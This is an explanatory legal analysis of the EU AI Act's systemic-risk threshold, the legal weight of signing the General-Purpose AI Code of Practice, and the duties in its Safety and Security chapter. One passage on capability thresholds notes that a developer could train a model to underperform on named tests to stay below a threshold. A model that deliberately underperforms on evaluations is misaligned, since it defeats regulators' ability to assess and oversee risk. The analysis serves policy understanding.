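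If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute, its limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the modification will take 5 × 10^24. The company would be well below its limit of 10^25 if it knew the original figure, but if it could not find or estimate that figure, it would exceed the fallback limit and count as a provider. A company therefore has good reason to ask the original developer for the number.

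A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on the stricter duties, including the duty to notify, because the Commission presumes that the new version has high-impact capabilities too. Its ordinary documentation duties cover only its own changes. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications were large enough to make a company a provider, but it expected more as companies used more compute for them.

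A company that modifies an existing model can predict its position better than a developer that trains one from scratch, because it can plan to use less than a third of the original model's training compute and keep to that limit. However, compute is a weak measure of some changes. Removing a model's safeguards may take very little training yet greatly increase the risk, which would meet the Commission's underlying test but not its rule of thumb. One of six external studies published in October 2025 by the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, proposes classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour. This would probably catch more of the dangerous cases, but the company would have to test the modified model before it knew its status.

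It can also be unclear who has modified a model, because many customers fine-tune it through the developer's own service and never hold a copy of its parameters. The Commission decides this case by case, and control over the parameters may be an important factor.

### Proposals to change the threshold

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the strict duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. When the Code came out in July 2025, they warned that the threshold had applied to a handful of models when the Act passed but might soon cover far more than the most advanced ones. Their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, cited estimates of hundreds of covered models within a few years.

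*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a 2026 article by Maldonado for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, cites a later projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower, so it would cover more models. One company can release several models, so these counts do not directly show how far the number of providers will exceed 15. Still, the chairs' assumption looks increasingly hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold.

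The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold and to set up a "rapid and reliable" way for developers to contest the presumption. They also wanted the Commission to explore thresholds based on other factors, including capabilities, and to state, as an enforcement priority, that the strict duties concern only risks specific to the frontier.

The threshold was still 10^25 in late November, according to the European Commission's online text of Article 51, which marks the Digital Omnibus's 2026 amendments and shows no change to the figure. The article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by delegated act, without a new law. The Commission has some of the groundwork for an amendment in the research service's studies on compute thresholds and on how to identify high-impact capabilities.

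A higher compute threshold would be the easiest change for developers to plan around. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a company planning to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would know before the run that the presumption would not apply. But a higher threshold would miss more models that are highly capable for their compute. Maldonado points to distillation, and to reasoning models, which use much of their compute to answer questions rather than in training. The Commission would have to designate more of these models individually, and their developers would not know in advance whether the strictest duties applied.

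Capability thresholds would fit the purpose of the tier better, but a developer can only forecast whether its model will reach one. If the threshold rises with every new frontier model, the developer does not know what level its model would have to reach. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing a fixed score on named tests and keeping it for perhaps a year. But a developer close to the threshold would then gain from a low score. It could choose weak testing methods or train the model to do badly on the named tests, so the AI Office would need to run at least some of the tests itself.

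A faster way to contest the presumption seems the most practical of the chairs' proposals. Without any change to the Act, the Commission could promise in its guidelines to answer within a set number of weeks. It could also suspend some of the costlier duties while it considers a plausible case, but this would probably need legislation because Article 52 does not provide for it. To meet a short deadline, the AI Office would need enough technical staff to judge forecasts of model performance quickly, and if rushed it might reject doubtful cases to be safe. Still, a developer planning a launch would find even an early rejection more useful than an acceptance after release.

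## What legal protection does signing the EU Code of Practice give?

Once a developer knows, or has to assume, that the strict duties cover its model, it must be able to show that it meets them. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act, it can comply with a harmonised standard, follow a code of practice, or use "alternative adequate means", which are measures of its own choosing that the Commission assesses. Following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets a developer "demonstrate compliance", but only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity.

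Descriptions of the Code often blur this difference. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, for example, says that regulators will generally treat adherence as proof of compliance. Regulators may do so, but a developer has no right to such treatment.

### Presumption or evidence?

Scholars disagree about whether complying with the Code provides a presumption of conformity. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says it does, but only in passing and without citing any authority. Other scholars say it does not. The law firm Mishcon de Reya took the same view in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), a note from the month the Code came out.

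The first reading has some merit. The Act lets developers "rely on" a code, and a developer could fairly ask how much protection that gives if the Commission can still find against it. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, do state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". But this does not settle the matter, because a presumption of conformity is not conclusive either, and the Commission can rebut it.

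The wording of Article 53(4) suggests that following a code of practice has a different legal effect from complying with a harmonised standard. It allows developers to use codes to demonstrate compliance, but grants a presumption of conformity to those that comply with harmonised standards. The legislators would have had no reason to describe the two routes differently if they had the same effect. Recital 117, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes the same distinction.

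The European Parliament and Council later clarified, in recital 41 of their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital cannot override an article, but this one explains why the legislators had just amended the article on codes, so a court would have little reason to read the text the other way. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the Omnibus on other points, but their reading on this one is wrong.

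Suppose the Commission suspects that a developer's evaluations missed a serious cybersecurity risk. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on evaluations, the Commission would have to presume that it complied and produce evidence to the contrary. Following the Code would create no such presumption, so the Commission could weigh that fact with all the others and still conclude that the evaluations were inadequate.

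For fines, the gap is probably narrower than it looks. The Commission must always prove both an infringement and fault before it can impose one. A developer that carried out measures the Commission had assessed as adequate would have a good defence against a charge of negligence, although no court has tested this. That defence would help much less against an order to restrict or withdraw a model, because the Commission can issue one without proving fault.

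### No harmonised standard is in sight

Developers of general-purpose models cannot currently get the stronger protection. As of early 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for these developers' duties, and it appears not to have requested one since.

Experience with high-risk AI systems suggests that developers of general-purpose models would wait a long time for standards even after the Commission requested them. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023, and their delay was one reason legislators gave for postponing the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The postponement was part of the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Developers of general-purpose models got no such postponement.

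Under Article 53(4), developers may rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard is published. Read literally, this means the Code would lose its legal function the day a standard came out, and a company with several years of procedures built around the Code would have to check them all against the new text. The Act provides no transition period. However, under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage the adaptation of codes in light of emerging standards, so the Code and the standard might well resemble each other by then.

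### How the Code came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no codes of practice for general-purpose models, and neither Parliament nor the Council asked for them in its own version. Negotiators added them in the final closed talks between the three institutions. The idea apparently came from an informal paper of November 2023, in which the French, German and Italian governments objected to imposing untested rules on foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead.

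Signing a code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to satisfy the Commission in another way. The Commission could also have imposed its own common rules if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025. Those rules might have been more burdensome, which gave developers a reason to take part in drafting the code.

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024, and its first consultation drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that autumn. Thirteen independent experts, whom the AI Office chose but did not pay, wrote three drafts and a final text. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. Model developers had separate workshops with the experts, while other participants were mostly limited to written comments and a few large meetings.

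The experts who drafted the Code could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and sometimes did, whereas European standards bodies work by consensus. Nobody voted on the final text. This procedure was much faster than standard-setting, and it kept the companies that would benefit from lax conditions from writing the text. It also meant that the Code had no official authority when it was published, so a developer could not safely treat it as the regulator's view until the regulator had endorsed it.

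### Who had to approve it?

Even the form of that endorsement was unclear, because Article 53(4) refers to an "approved" code and the original Article 56 described two procedures that might have counted as approval. In one, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and published their view. In the other, the Commission could "approve" a code through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts under the member states' supervision, giving the code "general validity" throughout the EU.

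The word "approve" appeared only in the second procedure, the implementing act. On a literal reading, developers that signed the Code would have gained no legal benefit until the Commission adopted such an act. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) predicted that it would.

The Commission took the other view, stating in its July 2025 guidelines that developers could rely on a code once the AI Office and the Board had assessed it as adequate. Both assessments appeared on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. In its opinion, the Commission confirmed that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's reading had a good precedent in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, under which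 a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct and the Commission may separately give it general validity. Still, for about a year the Code's legal effect depended on an interpretation that a court could have rejected.

The Omnibus ended the uncertainty by deleting the second procedure. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties and publishes the result. It must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Recital 41 confirms that developers can rely on codes assessed as adequate. The August 2025 assessments presumably still count, because the Act treats the AI Office as part of the Commission.

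Online copies of the article differ, so readers may want to check which one they have. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* prints the new paragraph alongside the old one, which includes the deleted power. Holistic AI's *Article 56* gives only the amended text.

The deletion also matters to developers that have not signed. The Act never explained what general validity would mean for them, but on one plausible reading, the Code would have become the only accepted way for any developer to demonstrate compliance. The Commission can no longer give the Code general validity. It could still impose common rules if it found the Code inadequate, and it must keep evaluating whether the Code achieves its objectives. A signatory therefore cannot assume that an assessment from 2025 will hold for a model it releases in 2028.

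### How the Commission treats signatories and others

Most of the practical benefits of signing come from announcements by the European Commission, not from the Act. The Commission sets out the main ones in its answers to questions about signing. In the table, "announcement" means the Commission has said how it intends to act but could change its mind.

| Matter | Signatory | Non-signatory | Basis |
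|---|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follows the Code | Reports its own measures and shows that they are adequate | The Act |
| Explaining the measures | By reference to the Code | For instance, through a gap analysis that compares its measures with the Code's | Announcement |
| Focus of monitoring | Whether it keeps its commitments | Whether its own measures satisfy the duties | Announcement |
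| Requests for information and model access | Possible | Possible, and perhaps more frequent, throughout the model's lifecycle | Powers in the Act; frequency by announcement |
| Incomplete measures soon after the Code's publication | The AI Office assumes good faith and helps | No such promise | Announcement |
| Size of a fine | The Commission takes commitments into account | No reduction on this ground | The Act |

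The first practical benefit of signing is that the developer faces a narrower set of questions. If the Commission mainly checks whether a signatory has kept its commitments, the developer can prepare for that check in advance. A developer with its own approach has to convince officials that its methods are good enough, and it may not learn their view until after release. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page also mentions a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to help ensure the Code is applied coherently. Members probably learn earlier than others how officials interpret a disputed measure.

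The good-faith promise was always limited, and by now it is probably worth little. The Commission justified it by the Code's recent publication and gave the example of cybersecurity measures that take time to install. It said a signatory with gaps would "not necessarily" have broken its commitments, so some gaps could still be breaches. The Commission set no end date, but a developer that has still not installed the measures in December 2026, seventeen months after publication, can hardly argue that the Code is too new. A company that signs for the first time now may not benefit at all, since the promise refers to the age of the Code, not to when the company signed.

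Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission says it may treat commitments that a developer has carried out as a mitigating factor. Neither text gives a percentage, so a developer deciding whether to sign cannot calculate how much signing would reduce a fine. A reduction also seems least likely for large fines, because a signatory facing one has probably failed to carry out some of its commitments.

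The Commission says it will typically need to request more detail from non-signatories, including about changes to their models after release, because it knows less about how they comply. This explanation is reasonable. But if information were the only concern, a non-signatory that volunteered a report as detailed as a signatory's would face no more requests than a signatory does, and the Commission has not promised that.

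Signing also has a drawback, because a signatory commits to regularly giving the AI Office information about its models and risk management, which officials could use to spot a breach.

The package looks like a general policy rather than terms offered only to frontier developers. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* describes very similar terms for a separate code on labelling AI-generated material. Under that code, adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance, authorities may reduce fines, and non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

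### Signing in part, withdrawing and refusing

A developer can sign the Code while it is still planning a training run, because the Commission accepts signatures from potential future providers and has set no deadline. The developer then knows which measures officials will use to judge it, but not yet how demanding some of them will be for its model.

The Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier count was 26, so some of the smaller signatories seem to have left the list. Meta and well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it.

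xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It had publicly criticised the Code's copyright provisions as overreach. The Commission accepted the partial signature but noted that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance with its transparency and copyright duties by alternative means. For those duties, xAI is in the same position as a company that has signed nothing.

It is unclear whether the Act allows xAI to sign only the safety chapter. Article 56(7) provides for partial adherence only where the developer of a model without systemic risk limits itself to the duties in Article 53. The argument for xAI's position is that the Code's three chapters were written separately and in effect work as three codes for three sets of duties. The question will probably never reach a court, because developers like having the choice and the Commission has decided to offer it.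 The Commission also lets a company with no systemic-risk model sign the safety chapter voluntarily if it specifies which of its models will follow the measures.

A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, and the Commission has announced no penalty for doing so. A developer that withdrew would still have to comply with the Act and show its compliance by alternative means. Withdrawal would not undo an earlier breach, and a developer that left shortly after an incident might draw closer scrutiny from officials.

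Signing also does not commit a developer to future versions of the Code. The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027, and it will invite signatories to sign any updated text. The Commission has not explained how it would treat a company that kept to the 2025 version after others had signed a newer one. If the newer text better reflected the state of the art, the old measures would be weaker evidence of compliance with Article 55.

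Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that its measures went far beyond the AI Act.

His second argument is the better one. If the Code does ask for more than the law requires, a signatory takes on extra work in exchange for announcements that the Commission could change. A company that believes this is entitled to do less and defend its choice. The first argument is less convincing, because the duties in the Act are vaguer than the Code, and Meta has to meet them either way. By refusing to sign, Meta avoided uncertainty about what the Code's commitments mean but accepted more uncertainty about what the Commission will regard as adequate. The Code may still affect Meta, because once most leading developers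 follow a practice, the Commission can point to it as the state of the art when it assesses a company that does not.

### How voluntary is the Code?

Critics questioned whether the Code was truly voluntary as soon as it appeared. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reported the doubts of Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, two lawyers at the firm William Fry, who pointed out that a signatory that falls short may receive help and the benefit of the doubt. The gap analysis adds to the pressure to sign because it measures non-signatories against the Code too. A developer that rejects the Code still has to go through it measure by measure and justify each departure.

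Harmonised standards have a similar effect. Companies can in theory find their own technical solutions, but Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that they usually follow the standard because of the extra cost and administrative difficulty of doing otherwise.

The reply is that the law lets developers comply without signing. Article 53(4) expressly provides for developers that do not sign, and scholars who disagree about the presumption agree that signing is optional. Gardhouse and colleagues also state that the Code does not prevent developers from using alternative strategies, citing Zlatko Grigorov and Ludivine Stewart's chapter on Article 56 in the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*.

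The Omnibus has strengthened the reply by removing the Commission power that might have made the Code the only accepted route. The gap analysis is also less of a burden than it first appears. The Commission expects it, but the Act does not require it, and a developer can use it to argue that a different measure works better, as a company with an unusual model might have good reason to do.

In practice, some companies are freer than others to decline to sign the Code. Meta can afford to defend its own approach and answer a steady flow of requests for information. A smaller developer that has just crossed the compute threshold would probably find it cheaper to sign, even if it thought some of the measures pointless. The Code is close to compulsory for that developer, but without a code it would still have had to pay to work out its own interpretation of Article 55.

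### What signing does not cover

A signatory remains subject to all of the Commission's powers, and some duties lie outside the Code. Article 56 lists the summary of training content among the subjects for a code, but the AI Office produced the template for it separately, and all providers have to use it whether or not they sign. The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 is also outside the Code, so a developer could keep every commitment in the Code and still face a fine for notifying late.

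A developer can use the Code's copyright chapter to show that it has the copyright policy the AI Act requires, but not that it was allowed to copy a particular book or photograph. The chapter states that its measures "do not affect compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights". If a publisher sues over the use of its books in training, the developer cannot use its signature as a defence. At most, its records might help it to show that it respected a publisher's request not to use the material. Mishcon de Reya's note warns that the Code creates no presumption of compliance with data protection law either.

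The Code also does not protect a developer from private claims for damages. People who suffer harm can sue under national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may consider what a careful developer would have done, and a defendant could reasonably cite the Code as evidence of good practice. But courts do not have to accept the Commission's assessment that the Code's measures are adequate. A claimant could also use the Code, by showing that the developer had promised a measure and failed to carry it out.

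Signing publicly can even create a new legal risk. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can count as misleading consumers if the commitment was firm and verifiable and the company told consumers it was bound by the code. A developer that advertises its signature might therefore face a claim over a commitment that the AI Act itself did not require.

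## What must a signatory do, and how far can it predict that in advance?

The Code's Safety and Security chapter (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) breaks the duties in Article 55 down into ten commitments. A developer can learn from them which documents it has to write, what they must contain and when they are due, but not how much risk is acceptable, because each signatory proposes its own limits and has to justify them to the AI Office.

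### The safety framework and its tiers

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. The most important part is a set of risk tiers, or levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Every signatory needs tiers for four risks: loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. If tiers do not suit another systemic risk it identifies, the signatory may use different criteria for that risk.

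For each tier, the framework outlines the safeguards the signatory would need once a model reached that tier. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and can draw on forecasts made with other developers. Under the chapter's recitals, the AI Office treats what a signatory tells it about future developments as subject to change, so a wrong forecast alone presumably does not breach the Code.

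Suppose a developer defines a cyber tier as the ability to take over a simulated company network in 50% of attempts (the figures are invented). It must also apply a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that users might get around. With a margin of 15 percentage points, it would treat the tier as reached at 35%. If the finished model succeeds in 40% of attempts, the developer must put that tier's safeguards in place before release, such as limiting access to vetted customers. Even if it had forecast a result of 20%, it could look up what to do next in its own framework.

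A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

### Testing before release

The framework also has to name trigger points for lighter evaluations, which are often automated. A developer can tie the trigger points to dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development or wider access for users, as long as it explains its choice. It can therefore schedule the tests in advance, but it cannot plan for the results, and a worrying one may require a broader assessment in the middle of training.

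Before release, the signatory carries out a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one through model evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. The evaluators must try to draw out everything the model can do, using a version with few safeguards where appropriate. The chapter considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. If the signatory cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, it may proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

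The signatory then explains its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report gives the reasons the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge what the model did. It also outlines how the signatory intends to improve the model over the next six months.

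### A worked timeline

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that its training run will pass the compute threshold, and it plans to release the model on 1 June. The dates below ignore public holidays.

| Date | Step | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold |
| 30 March | Open a call for outside evaluators | Own planning: 20 business days before evaluations start |
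| 12 April | Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notification |
| 19 April | Give the AI Office access to the framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 27 April | Start the main evaluations | Own planning: 20 business days, with results by 24 May |
| 1 June | Release the model and provide the Model Report | Report due by the time of release |
| 22 June | Provide the full report, if the developer qualifies for a delay | Up to 15 business days after release |
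| 1 December | Provide an updated report, if the model is still among the company's most capable | Six months after the first report |
| 1 June 2028 | Assess the framework again | Twelve months after release, or sooner if problems arise |

The developer has to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies on 15 March, it has until 12 April, even though the two-week rule alone would allow it to wait until 18 May. The two-week rule would matter only if the developer released the model before 26 April. Postponing the release to September would not give it more time. If it notified earlier, on 1 March, it would have to confirm its framework by 29 March.

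Confirming a framework means obtaining the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. An established signatory should already have a framework and mainly needs to keep it up to date. A company that crosses the threshold for the first time has six weeks, from 1 March to 12 April, to write one and get it through its board or whoever else must approve it. It could start from a sample framework by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The sample is based mainly on this chapter and has sections on tiers and timelines, but METR does not promise that a company using it will fully comply with the Code.

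The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Model Report as due before release. Measure 7.7 is slightly more lenient. The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, but it can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. A developer that delays must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. It must still finish the full assessment before release.

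The AI Office does not have to approve the framework or the Model Report, and the chapter sets no deadline for it to comment on either. The developer could therefore meet every deadline, release the model on 1 June and learn only in the autumn that officials consider one of its tiers too lenient. The developer could reduce this risk by discussing the tiers with the AI Office when it submits the framework in April, but it has no right to an answer.

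### Which duties are easiest to predict?

The chapter is far more specific than the Act on cybersecurity. A signatory must protect its models against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. An appendix lists controls, including multi-factor authentication, encryption of stored model parameters with at least 256-bit security, and checks at least every six months on who has access. A signatory may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. It must still decide which stronger attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, it should expect.

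A model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. More developers can use this exemption as open models improve, but a developer cannot be sure of qualifying until it has tested its own model.

| Duty | What a developer can plan for | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Contents and deadlines | Whether the AI Office will find the tiers appropriate |
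| Evaluations | Stages, outside evaluators and usually at least 20 business days | Which methods will be state of the art at release |
| Security | Listed controls and a minimum type of attacker | Which stronger attackers to expect |
| Serious incidents | A first report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether the model contributed to the harm |
| Decision to release | A written justification with a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable |

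The incident deadlines are the most precise. For example, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report that it was involved in a death. Each period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that the model was involved.

Evaluations are much harder to plan because many must be at least "state of the art". The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at the time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice. A developer therefore cannot protect itself just by doing what its competitors do. It may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

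For some tasks, a state of the art may not exist. The chapter requires state-of-the-art risk modelling, which means working out how a model could cause harm. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed five research traditions, compared two leading approaches and held a workshop with 22 experts, but they ended with an agenda of open questions rather than a method that companies could adopt. A developer's best protection is probably the record it must already keep of why it chose each method. If a better method appears a year later, the record can show that the choice was reasonable at the time.

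Literal compliance is not always enough either. By signing, developers accept that officials will interpret the measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company might place its trigger points so far apart that a model could acquire a dangerous ability between two tests. It would have named and explained its trigger points, as the chapter requires, but would struggle to argue that they served that purpose. This approach makes loopholes harder to exploit, but it also gives companies that follow the text in good faith less certainty.

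This may explain why critics of the final Code made apparently opposite complaints. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that a group of members of the European Parliament thought the Code created legal uncertainty, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called it overly prescriptive. Both descriptions seem fair, since the chapter prescribes the process in detail but specifies little about the result.

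### Do developers get to choose their own limits?

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that the AI Office must enforce the rules using definitions that developers partly set themselves and that officials cannot easily compare. She adds that developers make important choices about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

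The objection has merit, but signatories have less freedom than it suggests. They must define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so a company cannot put its model in the top tier and stop looking for greater dangers. The company must also show how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Martino Lena is too pessimistic about disclosure by signatories. They must explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed and keep records of other key decisions for officials to request, although the public sees at most a summary.

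The AI Office can also check these explanations. It receives the unredacted framework and may ask for more samples from the evaluations. As Martino Lena notes, Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let the Office demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. A developer that set an absurdly high tier would have to defend it to officials who could test the model.

The criteria give much less guidance on how high a reasonable tier should be. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve developers, nine of which used capability thresholds. A model met OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gave novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "High" level also covered meaningful help for an expert developing a new threat, which OpenAI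 placed in its higher "Critical" category if the threat was highly dangerous. Google DeepMind considered how much a model would add to expected harm at a severe scale. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

Several of these policies are older than the Code, so their differences do not prove that any company breaches it. Each threshold could also be reasonable on its own. But a new developer could not work out from them which thresholds the AI Office would accept. Letting companies set their own tiers therefore makes their internal planning easier but gives them little guidance on how officials will judge the plan.

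### OpenAI's published account

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises the framework the company adopted under the Code. OpenAI said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that the document explains how the company's safety and security practices align with emerging legal requirements, including the Code. The document is a useful example of how a well-resourced signatory interprets the chapter.

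OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN threats and loss of control. In the highest cyber tier, a model with tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI says that, as a safety margin, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

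However, the summary sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before release. That may well be right for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model at scale. But the chapter requires tiers for four risks, including manipulation, so OpenAI's position in the public text is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1. The summary also doesn't estimate when models will reach the next tiers. The unredacted version that the AI Office receives could include both the missing tiers and these estimates.

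Some of OpenAI's wording is also looser than the Code's. The Code requires an updated Model Report every six months for a company's most capable models unless an exception applies, for example because the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether to update, and need not if capabilities have not "materially" changed. It also says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, whereas signatories commit to running them throughout a model's life. OpenAI may do more in practice than it promises in public. Still, if one of the largest signatories reads the text this way, a smaller one can hardly be confident about what the AI Office will accept.

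### When a model changes after release

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. This could be further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer or a new kind of use. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new full assessment and update the report before it offers the changed model to customers.

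Suppose the developer in the timeline wants its model to control a web browser from 1 September 2027, and this would materially increase what the model can do. If evaluations take 20 business days, the developer would have to start them by 4 August. It could avoid much of this work by testing the model with the browser in the spring, since the chapter already requires developers to evaluate a model with the tools they plan to give it, and they do not have to repeat earlier work that is still valid. A developer that knows its product plans early can therefore reduce later delays.

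Other triggers are outside the developer's control. A serious incident or near miss involving another company's similar model can make an update necessary, as can a materially better evaluation method. In these cases the developer should finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time", which the chapter does not define.

The Code has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, has to meet these conditions:

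- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, which the chapter assumes for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference model, separately for each systemic risk. The new model qualifies under these conditions:

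- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On light but state-of-the-art benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

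If the developer is uncertain about the benchmark scores or other differences, it must allow a wide enough safety margin. If the model qualifies for a given risk, the developer does not need outside evaluators for that risk, either before release or in later monitoring. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also does not need to provide the six-monthly updates, and it may not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still assess the model and send the AI Office a Model Report explaining how the model meets the conditions.

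These rules help most with a smaller or cheaper version of a model the developer has already assessed. They will rarely help with a new flagship model, which is meant to score higher. The developer needs benchmark results to know whether a model qualifies, but in the timeline it would have to start looking for outside evaluators on 30 March, perhaps before it had those results. If the reference model later stops qualifying as safe, the developer has six months to find another one or carry out the duties it had skipped.

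### How the meaning of the Code develops

A signatory's duties can also become clearer, or stricter, without any change to the text, because the chapter must, by its own terms, be interpreted in line with AI Office guidance. Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk, is an example. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must assign four roles: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Unusually, the measure includes a small presumption of compliance for a company that assigns the roles in a specified way, as appropriate for the risks of its models. For instance, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development.

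Even this measure left questions open. OpenAI says the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but the presumption requires a specific committee of the supervisory board or a suitable independent body. The subsidiary's board might count as a suitable independent body, or OpenAI might have to rely on the measure's more general wording.

On 28 October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It examines the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. A company planning a release in June 2027 can use the checklist from the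 start, but one that allocated the roles in 2025 may have to reorganise, or at least record why its own arrangement works as well. The report offers recommendations, and it is unclear whether a publication of this kind counts as guidance that signatories have to follow.

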